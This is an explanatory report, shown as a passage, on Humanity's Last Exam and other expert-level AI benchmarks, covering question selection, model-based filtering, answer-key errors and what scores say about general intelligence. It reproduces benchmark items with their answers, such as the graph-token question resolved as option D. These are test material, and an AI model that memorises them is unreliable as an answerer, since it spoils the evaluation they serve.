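# Humanity's Last Exam and Other Broad Expert-Level Tests as Measures of General Intelligence

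## What are broad expert-level exams for AI, and what could "general intelligence" mean here?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from more than a hundred academic subjects, written to test large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, released it in January 2025. Several broad exams came before it. Readers often take a high score on such exams as a sign that AI is approaching general intelligence, an inference that needs some care because the term has at least three meanings in the research literature and an exam score bears on each differently.

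### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Every model gets the same tasks and is scored the same way, so other researchers can repeat the measurement. HLE and similar exams use closed-ended questions, each with one short answer that a computer can mark right or wrong. For one HLE question, the model must state how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. It gets no credit for explaining the anatomy without giving the correct number.

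About 24% of the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are multiple choice with five or more options, and the rest require an exact short answer. Around 14% of all questions include an image that the model has to interpret. Every model receives the same instruction to set out its reasoning and then give a final answer. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the final answer with the one the exam's makers recorded as correct, and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. Because only the final answer is graded, a model gets full credit for a lucky guess and none for a sound argument with a slip in the last line.

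When HLE came out, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7%, meaning it answered about 68 of the 2,500 questions correctly. A program that picked options at random would get at most one in five of the multiple-choice questions right, or just under 5% of the whole exam, so GPT-4o may have done worse than chance. Low scores were to be expected, because the exam's makers had set out to admit only questions that leading models of the time failed. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in accuracy near zero are weak evidence of progress.

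The opposite problem is saturation, when leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them and researchers need a harder one. If one model gets 91% and another 92%, the difference may be due to a few ambiguous questions, and a much better third model could score only slightly higher.

### From MMLU to HLE

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) thought the existing language tests were too narrow. The tests covered linguistic skill and the sort of common sense that almost every child has, while the models had trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books. The best models had beaten the human scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, about a year after its release, and had done the same on SuperGLUE, its harder 2019 successor, in about the same time. Yet the paper noted that these models remained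 well below people at understanding language as a whole.

Their replacement, MMLU, has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. The questions range in level from elementary mathematics to professional law. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 43.9% overall, with subject scores ranging from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. Guessing would score 25%, and the three smaller versions did no better than that. In one trial GPT-3 correctly completed the rule for the order of arithmetic operations, but in another it gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2.

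Hendrycks and colleagues thought MMLU would likely be "an enduring and informative goalpost". It outlasted GLUE, but by the time HLE was released, leading models had scored above 90%, roughly its creators' estimate for human experts. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. Models improved quickly on those too.

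Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, directs the Center for AI Safety and is one of HLE's senior authors. He says the idea for HLE followed a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought existing tests such as MMLU were too easy. The organisers wanted to keep MMLU's breadth while raising the difficulty to the limits of specialist knowledge. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions.

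Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has an ambitious name, and the 2025 abstract by Phan and colleagues described it as designed to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The version that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published in *Nature* in January 2026 had a plainer title, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It replaced "final" with "expert-level" and used only the initials HLE in the body of the article. The contact address on the 2025 version began with "agibenchmark", but both versions include the caveat that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own or that it amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for a machine whose intelligence is as general as a person's.

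HLE may be becoming too easy for the best models, as MMLU did. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answers about 80% of HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version that the same two organisations released in September 2026.

### Three meanings of general intelligence

Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence. Much of the confusion over exam scores comes from treating three different ideas as one: a general factor behind test results, competence across many kinds of tasks, and efficiency in learning new skills.

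The general factor comes from psychology. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) compared English schoolchildren's standing in Classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell two tones apart. Every pair of measures correlated positively. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The weakest correlation, between musical talent and the ability to tell two tones apart, was 0.40.

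Spearman wanted to know how much of this agreement came from a common source. Marks contain errors, and errors pull correlations down, so he corrected for them:

corrected correlation = r(pq) / √(r(pp) × r(qq))

Here r(pq) is the average correlation between the tests in one group and the tests in another, while r(pp) and r(qq) are the average correlations within each group. Two Latin tests correlated with each other at 0.66, two French tests at 0.71, and the Latin tests with the French ones at 0.59. The formula gives 0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.86. Squaring this gives the share common to both languages, 74%, and the remaining 26% is specific to each. Spearman kept getting values close to 1 for less similar activities, and he concluded that one "common fundamental Function", or possibly a group of functions, produced the correlations. Psychologists now call this the general factor, or *g*. Spearman's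 account proved too simple, and a popular later view places *g* at the top of a hierarchy of narrower abilities.

A general factor is a pattern in the scores of many test-takers on many tests, so a single exam total can't reveal one. To look for one in AI, researchers need results for many models on many separate tests, so they can check whether models that do well in chemistry also tend to do well in law. They also have to consider simpler explanations for any pattern they find. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in one large collection of model scores appeared to be a proxy for model size.

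Competence across many tasks is a property that a single system can have, whatever the scores of others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, distilled a large collection of definitions into one phrase: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent, in this usage, is anything that acts on its surroundings and receives information back. The goal takes the form of rewards, much as a trainer guides an animal with food. Their formal measure adds up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate, within certain technical limits:

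Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment. Simple environments therefore get more weight than complicated ones. Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because it has infinitely many terms and no general procedure finds K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the definition is theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

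A practical test in the same spirit would need to sample many kinds of situation, including some in which the agent acts, sees the result and tries again. HLE covers many subjects (though 41% of its questions are mathematics) but essentially one kind of situation, in which a model reads a question and returns a short answer. Legg and Hutter also doubted that knowledge alone is enough. A library contains a great deal of information, they argued, but an intelligent agent must be able to use what it knows for some purpose. HLE questions do require models to use knowledge, often in several steps, but always for the narrow purpose of producing a short answer.

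In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. He uses chess to explain why skill alone is not enough. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and an observer can infer a general ability to learn from the player's skill. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its programmers may have supplied the skill. Chollet argues that developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like if they can give it unlimited built-in knowledge or training data.

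Testing this requires tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before, along with some account of the system's prior knowledge and practice. In Chollet's view, adding subjects to an exam does not help much if developers know the subjects in advance and can prepare for them. He made this criticism of GLUE and SuperGLUE, and it seems to apply equally to MMLU and HLE. HLE's organisers keep some questions private to detect models that do well only on the public ones. This guards against memorised answers, but much less against heavy training on questions of the same type.

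Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, a question that helps separate competence from learning. The adult can do far more, but the child may adapt to new situations more quickly. A language model trained on a large share of the world's written text is an extreme version of the adult. Even excellent performance across a hundred subjects may not show how much instruction it would need to master an unfamiliar one.

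Whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a psychological test profile or skill acquisition. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that the models could replace human labour. These individual verdicts are tentative because the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and Aguilera Briones was the only person who selected and scored the definitions. A strong enough model might satisfy all of the definitions, but otherwise people can agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a model is generally intelligent.

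### Reliability and construct validity

Psychologists expect two properties of any test, including the written test on road signs and stopping distances that learner drivers take in many countries. The first is reliability, which means that repeated measurements give about the same result. If a learner scored 60% on Monday and 90% on Tuesday without studying in between, the test would be unreliable, and an examiner could conclude little from either score.

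Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The theory test is probably a good measure of whether someone knows the rules of the road, but it is a poor measure of whether they can drive, because a person who has never touched a steering wheel can pass it every time. High reliability does not fix that. Validity can also decline while marks hold steady or rise, for instance if learners get hold of the questions and memorise the answers without understanding the signs. An examiner could check validity by seeing whether the test covers all the important rules, whether marks agree with results on the practical test, and whether people with high marks later have fewer accidents.

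Construct validity dates from work by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, and it suits qualities, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the concept to AI, using intelligence as its example. A model that does well on a valid measure of intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but a high score on an invalid one may be irrelevant or even misleading. Kearns says that users care whether a model can do mathematics and do not much care how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

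Whether a test is valid depends on the claim its scores are used to support. Phan and colleagues propose that high performance on HLE would indicate expert-level capability on closed-ended academic questions, a claim that stays close to the task. A claim about general intelligence goes much further beyond the task, and the evidence it needs depends on the meaning chosen: correlations across many models and tests, success in many kinds of environment, or rapid learning of something new.

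Benchmark designers have often failed to justify such steps. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and 53% presented any evidence of construct validity.

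## How is an exam like HLE built?

The way the organisers chose questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) partly determines what a score on it can show. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked experts around the world for questions and tried each one on the leading AI models of the time. They passed the questions the models got wrong to human reviewers, and only a small share of all submissions made it into the final exam.

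| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat the models | over 70,000 | |
| Questions sent to human reviewers | about 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review | about 6,000 | 46% |
| Final public set | 2,500 | 42% |

Most of these counts come from Phan and colleagues, but the number of candidates comes from the *Nature* version of their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The 70,000 may include repeated attempts at the same question, because contributors could revise a question and try it again. Some of the remaining candidates went into the organisers' private set.

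### The call for questions

The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* set a submission deadline of November 1, 2024. It strongly encouraged question writers to have at least five years in a technical industry job or to be PhD students or above. In early trials, the organisers had found that undergraduates' questions tended to be too easy for the models. Their rule of thumb was that a question is probably too easy if a randomly selected undergraduate can understand it. This rule favours questions full of specialist vocabulary, which don't always need the most thought.

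Contributors had to write their own questions and keep them off the internet, though they could reuse questions from exams they had set if those exams were not public. Answers had to be short and acceptable to other experts in the field. The organisers rejected questions that asked for proofs or explanations, questions about what is ethical, and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. Contributors submitted each question with its answer, a detailed solution, the subject, and their name and institution.

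The $500,000 prize pool awarded $5,000 to each of the 50 best questions and $500 to each of the next 500. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, Scale AI sponsored the prizes, organisers from both institutions judged the entries, and Scale AI's employees and current contractors could not win. Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and those with more accepted questions were listed higher. Co-authorship probably attracted many academics more than $500 did.

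Contributors could earn either reward only if the models failed to answer their question correctly. This gave them a reason to look for the models' weaknesses as well as for deep problems in their own fields, and the organisers relied on human reviewers to tell the two kinds of question apart.

### The check against AI models

The submission website automatically ran each question through several models. Text-only questions went to OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Questions with images went to all of these except o1-mini and o1-preview, which could not read images. GPT-4o also judged each model's final answer by comparing it with the contributor's.

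An exact-match question, which asks for a specific number, word or phrase, qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, because a model can pick the right option by luck. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding more options.

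Phan and colleagues also describe the multiple-choice rule as a requirement that the models do worse on average than random guessing. The two versions sometimes give different results. If one of six models correctly answers a text question with five options, the success rate is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing. If one of four models correctly answers an image question with five options, the rate is 25%, so the question fails the stricter version but passes the looser one.

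### The two rounds of human review

Phan and colleagues say they added human review because a model can fail a question that doesn't test any advanced knowledge. The reviewers came from Outlier, a Scale AI platform, and had graduate degrees in the fields they reviewed.

In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, which contributors could use to improve it. Reviewers gave scores from 0 to 5. A 0 meant the question was out of scope, unoriginal or otherwise not good enough, and a 1 or 2 meant it needed revisions. A 3 meant the question was hard enough but didn't need graduate-level or complex knowledge. A 4 meant it needed graduate-level knowledge or was sufficiently challenging, and a 5 meant the reviewer considered it perfect. The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to check the full solution if that would take more than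 five minutes.

For the second round, the organisers picked reviewers whose earlier work had been especially thorough. These reviewers saw the first-round feedback and scored questions on a new scale from 0 to 6. They gave a 3 to easy questions that the models happened to get wrong, and to questions that were "artificially difficult" because they needed a large calculation or a computer program. The models in the check had no calculator and could not run code, so such questions would have tested their lack of tools. A 4 was for borderline questions, a 5 for questions good enough to include, and a 6 for the best questions in a category. The organisers then made the final decision.

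According to the second rubric, a question worth a 5 had usually received a 3 in the first round. Many questions may therefore have entered HLE even though a reviewer thought they needed no graduate-level knowledge. The instructions also allowed a handful of riddles and questions about films and television, provided they were hard. Chess, classical ballet and poetry are among the fifty most common subjects. "Expert-level" fairly describes the typical HLE question, but some are closer to very difficult trivia.

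### Changes after the release

The exam had 3,000 public questions when Scale AI announced the first results in January 2025. The organisers then offered rewards to people who found serious errors, and closed that programme on March 21. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, they finalised the public set at 2,500 questions on April 3, after removing some questions and replacing some of those from a backup pool.

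The organisers also removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. They tested models with and without web search and flagged questions that a model answered correctly only with search. A person then reviewed each flagged question and decided whether to remove it. The search models were versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar, so a question could stay in the exam because the search tools of early 2025 failed to find an answer that was already online.

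The changes had little effect on scores. GPT-4o got 3.3% and o1 got 9.1% on the 3,000-question version, as The Decoder reported at the time. They got 2.7% and 8.0% on the final version.

The organisers kept accepting questions after the release and built a second private set from the thousands more they received. But a private set helps outsiders only if someone publishes scores on it, and as of August 2025 Scale AI's leaderboard listed results only for the public questions.

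### Two sample questions

HLE questions differ in whether they mainly require reasoning or rare knowledge. Two of the published samples show the difference well.

The first comes from computer science and concerns graphs, which in this context are sets of points joined by lines. Two tokens, numbered 0 and 1, stand at the two ends of a line. At each step a coin toss decides which token moves while the other stays put. The moving token goes to a randomly chosen neighbour of the point where the other token stands, which may be the point it just left. The question asks for which class of graphs this process always settles into a state where every possible placement of the two tokens is equally likely. There are five options:

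- A: all non-bipartite regular graphs
- B: all connected cubic graphs
- C: all connected graphs
- D: all connected non-bipartite graphs
- E: all connected bipartite graphs

A graph is connected if a path exists between any two points, and regular if every point has the same number of neighbours. In a cubic graph that number is three. A graph is bipartite if its points can be coloured red and blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one.

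If the token that stays put has *d* neighbours, the chance of any particular move is 1/2 × 1/*d*. The same token stays put in the reverse move, so the reverse move has the same chance. Once all placements are equally likely, they therefore remain so, whether or not the graph is regular. A and B are tempting because people who know that an ordinary random walk visits points with many neighbours more often might expect regularity to matter here.

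The tokens must also be able to reach every placement. This is impossible in a disconnected graph, because they never leave the part where they started. That rules out A, which includes disconnected graphs. It is also impossible in a bipartite graph. If token 0 starts on red and token 1 on blue, token 0 can only move to neighbours of a blue point, which are all red, so the tokens never swap colours. That rules out B, C and E, which all include bipartite graphs, such as the connected cubic graph formed by the corners and edges of a cube. A connected graph that is not bipartite has a loop with an odd number of lines, and the tokens can reach the remaining placements by going around it. They also cannot get stuck in a repeating cycle, because a token sometimes stays where it is. The answer is D.

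Anyone who knows the definitions can work out the answer with pencil and paper. A model could also find the right option without a full proof by thinking of a counterexample to each of the other four.

The hummingbird question is about how many paired tendons a small bone near the tail supports. The bone is one of a pair embedded in the sheet of tendon that anchors a muscle used to pull the tail down. General knowledge of birds may help a reader understand the Latin terms but is unlikely to help them find the number. For that, they need to have seen the bone in a dissection or read a description by someone who has.

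The answer is also a number, probably a small one, so a model could guess it correctly without any information about the bone. The check against six models reduces this risk somewhat, because it removes a question if any of them guesses right. The check probably also favours questions where the most natural guess is wrong.

A question's subject does not show whether it requires several steps of reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) began with 144 text-only, exact-match physics questions from HLE and excluded those that did not need multi-step physical reasoning, such as ones that asked for the exponents in little-known theories. That left 99, so even in physics, almost a third of these questions did not meet the study's standard for reasoning.

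### How the mix of subjects affects the score

Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE and engineering 4%. Every question counts equally, so mathematics has about ten times as much influence on the total score as engineering. The organisers wanted this emphasis because they thought hard mathematics would test reasoning that is useful in many fields. However, a model that is especially strong in mathematics can look better in other subjects than it is.

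The table shows how three models did on the text-only questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, run at its high reasoning setting, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could not read images. The shares in the second column refer to the whole exam. The last row was calculated for this report from the category scores in Phan and colleagues.

| Category | Share of HLE | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
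|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 18.6% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% | 8.4% | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| Physics | 9% | 15.3% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 5.2% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Other | 9% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| Chemistry | 7% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Engineering | 4% | 6.5% | 14.5% | 4.8% |
| **Published score** | | **13.4%** | **8.5%** | **7.8%** |
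| **Equal weight per category** | | **10.0%** | **8.5%** | **7.8%** |

When the eight categories are weighted equally, o3-mini's score falls from 13.4% to 10.0%, while o1's and DeepSeek-R1's stay the same. Its lead over DeepSeek-R1 shrinks from about five points to one and a half. Without mathematics and physics, DeepSeek-R1 has the highest average at 9.0%, followed by o1 at 8.0% and o3-mini at 7.7%. o3-mini's overall lead in the published scores therefore came almost entirely from those two subjects.

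If all categories are weighted equally, a few lucky guesses in a small one can noticeably change the average. Engineering had only about 62 text-only questions, judging by the percentages, so DeepSeek-R1's 14.5% amounts to nine correct answers and o3-mini's 6.5% to four. The choice of eight categories is also somewhat arbitrary, and weighting all hundred-odd subjects equally would give another result. A table of category scores, with the number of questions in each, is more informative than any single average.

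The *Nature* version reports that models did better on multiple-choice questions, which make up about a quarter of HLE, than on exact-match ones. Likely reasons include guessing and the model check's looser rule for multiple-choice questions.

### Why the first scores were so low

A simplified example shows what the model check does to scores. Suppose a draft exam has 1,000 exact-match questions. No current model can answer 500 of them. On each of the other 500, each of six models has a 30% chance of answering correctly every time it tries. Any of these models would score about 15% on the draft:

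(500 × 0 + 500 × 0.3) / 1,000 = 15%

The organisers now remove every question that at least one model answers correctly. All 500 impossible questions stay. A question from the other group stays only if all six models miss it, and the chance of that is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Around 59 of them survive, which leaves an exam of 559 questions. If one of the same six models takes this exam, it should get about 30% of the 59 right:

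(500 × 0 + 59 × 0.3) / 559 ≈ 3%

The model's score has dropped from 15% to 3%, although its abilities haven't changed. Impossible questions made up half of the draft and now make up almost 90% of the exam.

The drop is smaller under the multiple-choice rule, which allows one of the six models to answer correctly. The chance that at most one does is 0.7⁶ + 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵, or about 42%. Around 210 of the 500 easier questions would remain, and the model would score about 9%.

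The example also shows why the models used in the check can score above zero on an exam made of questions they failed. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it may later get a question right that it missed during the check. Phan and colleagues saw this happen and kept such questions. They describe the low scores as "partially by design". Repeated filtering would have pushed those models' scores closer to zero without making the questions any harder for an expert.

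Grok 2, a model from xAI, was not used in the check that removed questions models could answer. It still scored only 3.0%, so the questions were hard even for a model that had not helped select them. But the check does make some comparisons unfair. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o1 scored 8.0%, and only o1 had been used to remove questions it could answer. On an unfiltered exam, o1 might well have scored higher than DeepSeek-R1.

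The check can also exaggerate progress. A newer model might answer 60% of the easier group in the example and 10% of the questions that were impossible for the older models. It would score 35% on the draft, a little more than double an older model's 15%. On the filtered exam, it would score about 15% and the older model about 3%, a ratio of almost five to one.

Models tend to find the same questions hard, so real filters behave less neatly than the example. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of filtering on four existing datasets of language and common-sense questions. They used 18 models in turn to filter out easy questions, then tested all the models on what was left. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after it was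 filtered with one of the strongest models. The ranking of the models also depended on which one had done the filtering, and a model did especially badly on questions filtered by a model with the same origins.

The filters also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. The size of these effects may not carry over to HLE, because the models used were much smaller than today's and the filtering was more aggressive than HLE's single check. The concern about disputed questions probably still applies, because every model will usually fail a question whose answer key is wrong, however easy the question is.

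Filtering questions with one set of models also guarantees little about how later models will perform. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exams for judges. He showed Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options and removed the items it often got right. When tested the same way on the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%. Most of the other models he tested stayed close to chance, so the problem appeared mainly with stronger models. His filter was meant to catch guessable options rather than easy questions, but the same caution applies to HLE's multiple-choice questions, which are a minority of the exam.

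Organisers also cannot always repeat a filter later. The makers of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, used a version of GPT-3 to select some of the questions. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that GPT-3 models did much better on the rest, but could not build a matching new test for the whole set because the original model was no longer available.

### Other ways to make an exam hard

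Filtering questions with models remains popular. *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean exam questions with images, used four models to cut 68,214 questions to 3,466. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark about architecture, used models' failures more cautiously, treating a question that every model missed as possibly difficult, ambiguous or invalid. Its researchers started with 2,200 machine-generated questions and manually reviewed the 1,013 that at most two of four models answered correctly. All four models had missed only 147 of these, and one or two models had answered each of the other 866 correctly.

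GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, relies more on human experts. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote and checked its 448 multiple-choice questions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the aim as making the questions "Google-proof", so that answering them requires deep reasoning and not just a search engine. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a question could be included in GPQA Diamond, the most selective part, only if two independent experts both answered it correctly.

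GPQA Diamond's expert check provides evidence that a question is sound, which HLE's model check cannot. If two experts independently reach the recorded answer, the question is probably clear and the answer probably right, whereas a question that six models fail to answer correctly may be either hard or flawed. But expert checking is expensive, and it gets harder as questions become more specialised. Few people, for example, could independently confirm the number of tendons in the hummingbird question.

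The research group M-A-P and ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, built *SuperGPQA* (2025) to cover far more subjects, including fields that other exams neglect, such as agriculture, light industry and the service professions. It has 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate-level disciplines, with at least 50 in each. Questions have 9.67 options on average, so random guessing gives a score of about 10%.

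Experts, who had a PhD or were working towards one, first collected questions from textbooks and other sources they trusted. Students at leading Chinese universities then translated the questions, made them multiple-choice and wrote plausible wrong options. Finally, software and several AI models flagged suspicious questions, and experts reviewed these with full web access, typically spending more than half an hour on each. The team also used the models' accuracy to remove some of the easy questions, but did not require every model to get a question wrong.

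The team had originally let the students find the questions, and wasted much of its early funding on material that experts judged too easy or unreliable. Exercise websites were another expensive problem, because many of their published answers were wrong. Leading models often gave the same wrong answers with the same faulty reasoning, presumably because they had learned from those sites. The team concluded that a question is highly suspicious if several models choose the same wrong option. HLE's check would have let such a question through to the reviewers.

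SuperGPQA covers 285 disciplines, but science, engineering and medicine account for 77% of its questions. Science alone has 9,838, while sociology has 143. The overall score therefore reflects performance in some fields much more than in others, although each discipline has at least 50 questions, enough for at least a rough score of its own.

In results published in early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.8% on SuperGPQA and 8.5% on the text-only part of HLE. Much of this gap may come from how the two teams selected their questions. Neither score is much use for judging how close the model was to expert knowledge unless the reader knows which questions the organisers removed.

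## How many of the answers are wrong, and how much does it matter?

A model gets credit on HLE only when its answer matches the answer key, and some answers in the key are wrong. The organisers estimate that experts dispute about 15% of the public questions. An outside audit found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflict with published research. Errors on this scale lower every model's score, especially the best models' scores, but they have done little to change which model comes first.

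### The audit of chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published the outside audit in July 2025. It checked HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with its own agent, Crow, and with independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. For the other 20% or so, the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share more exactly at 29%. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

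The 321 questions make up 13% of HLE. If 29% of them have bad answers, that is about 93 questions, or just under 4% of the whole exam. FutureHouse did not check the other 87%, and mathematics, by far the largest subject, may have quite a different error rate.

Published papers are an imperfect standard for checking HLE's answers. HLE accepted questions that drew on unpublished research, so a correct answer may have no support in print. Papers can also be wrong, and a search agent can miss a relevant one. Even so, a question whose answer contradicts the literature makes a poor test, because a well-read expert would probably be marked wrong even if the contributor turned out to be right.

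### The organisers' figures

Phan and colleagues report lower figures, from a different procedure. Before the release, the organisers ran two audits, each on a sample of 300 questions. Reviewers from leading US research universities examined the questions, and the contributors could respond to objections. The organisers used the first audit mainly to identify error-prone types of question, such as open-ended questions, those with rounded numerical answers, and those from contributors whose submissions had often been rejected. They removed or revised similar questions, then drew a new sample for the second audit, in which the reviewers' disagreement rate was 15.4%.

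A random sample of 300 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the error rate for the whole exam could be between 11% and 20%. The organisers also hired students from top US universities to solve some questions in full, and used the results to correct more errors.

In response to FutureHouse, the organisers separately reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's approach. The choice of rule may therefore explain most of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29%.

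Counting a question as wrong whenever a single reviewer objects catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound questions, independently of one another, about 14% of sound questions (1 − 0.95³) will draw at least one objection. Phan and colleagues mention cases where one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer and the others did not. Some reviewers also rejected multiple-choice answers because they were not perfectly correct, although the contributor had meant to ask only for the most plausible option.

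The 25% could be too high, but the organisers' procedure could also have made the 18% too low. Contributors had a reason to defend their questions because they stood to gain prize money and co-authorship from them. A reviewer from a neighbouring speciality may well defer to a confident contributor who has worked on the topic for years.

None of these figures is strictly the share of recorded answers that are wrong, because two experts can disagree over unclear wording when the recorded answer is right, or agree on an answer that is wrong.

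### A disputed answer

One of the disputed questions is about language models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *HLE-Verified* as an example of a wrong answer key, though the contributor had a reasonable argument for the answer.

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and large models do this slowly. Speculative decoding is a way to speed them up. A small "draft" model quickly proposes the next few tokens, and the large "target" model checks them together. The target model accepts each token with probability

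min(1, P(target) / P(draft))

where P(target) and P(draft) are the probabilities that the two models give to that token. The HLE question asked what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, their ratio is 1, and every token should pass.

According to the answer key, however, the rate is below 1. The contributor reasoned that graphics chips use one routine to generate a single token and another to check several at once. The routines round numbers slightly differently, so the two probabilities may not match exactly.

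Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1 because they took the question to be about the algorithm, not the hardware. A model that answered from theory lost the point under the old key, but an engineer who has run this test on real chips might lose it under the new one. A better fix would probably have been to state in the question whether to ignore rounding.

Other errors are harder to dispute. The answer key for one mathematics question gave a general formula, and the reviewers showed that it was wrong by counting the small cases directly.

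### How a model filter collects wrong keys

Ríos traces the high error rate to how the organisers selected questions. They kept only questions that leading models failed, and a model nearly always "fails" a question whose answer key is wrong, because the correct answer doesn't match it.

Take 1,000 submitted questions, of which 50, or 5%, have wrong keys. Suppose the models fail 95% of these 50 and 15% of the 950 sound questions:

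- Wrong keys that pass the filter: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5
- Sound questions that pass the filter: 950 × 0.15 = 142.5
- Share of wrong keys among the survivors: 47.5 / 190 = 25%

In this invented example, the filter raises the share of wrong answer keys from 5% to 25%, even though contributors make no more mistakes. It lets through 190 of the 1,000 questions, or 19%, which is about the share of attempts that got past the models on HLE.

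The filter also hides contributors' mistakes from them. A contributor who makes an error in the last line of a solution sees every model give an answer different from their own, and may take this as proof that the question is hard.

After the filter, only the human reviewers could catch a wrong key, and the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Few people can check a graduate-level calculation in that time. If reviewers caught 40% of the wrong keys in the example and rejected no sound questions, 28.5 wrong keys would remain among 171 questions, or 17%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is why they paid outsiders to report errors after the release.

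Stronger models make the problem worse. If the models failed only 5% of the sound questions in the example, 47.5 sound questions would enter the exam, along with the same 47.5 questions with wrong answers, so half of the exam's answers would be wrong. A harder successor to HLE built in the same way would therefore need much more careful checking than HLE had.

### Repairing the exam

Zhai and colleagues tried to check and repair all 2,500 questions. They treated each question as three parts: the problem, the final answer and the contributor's worked solution.

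In the first stage, outside experts judged whether each part was sound. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Alibaba's own experts then weighed the evidence and kept 668 questions, or 27% of the exam, unchanged.

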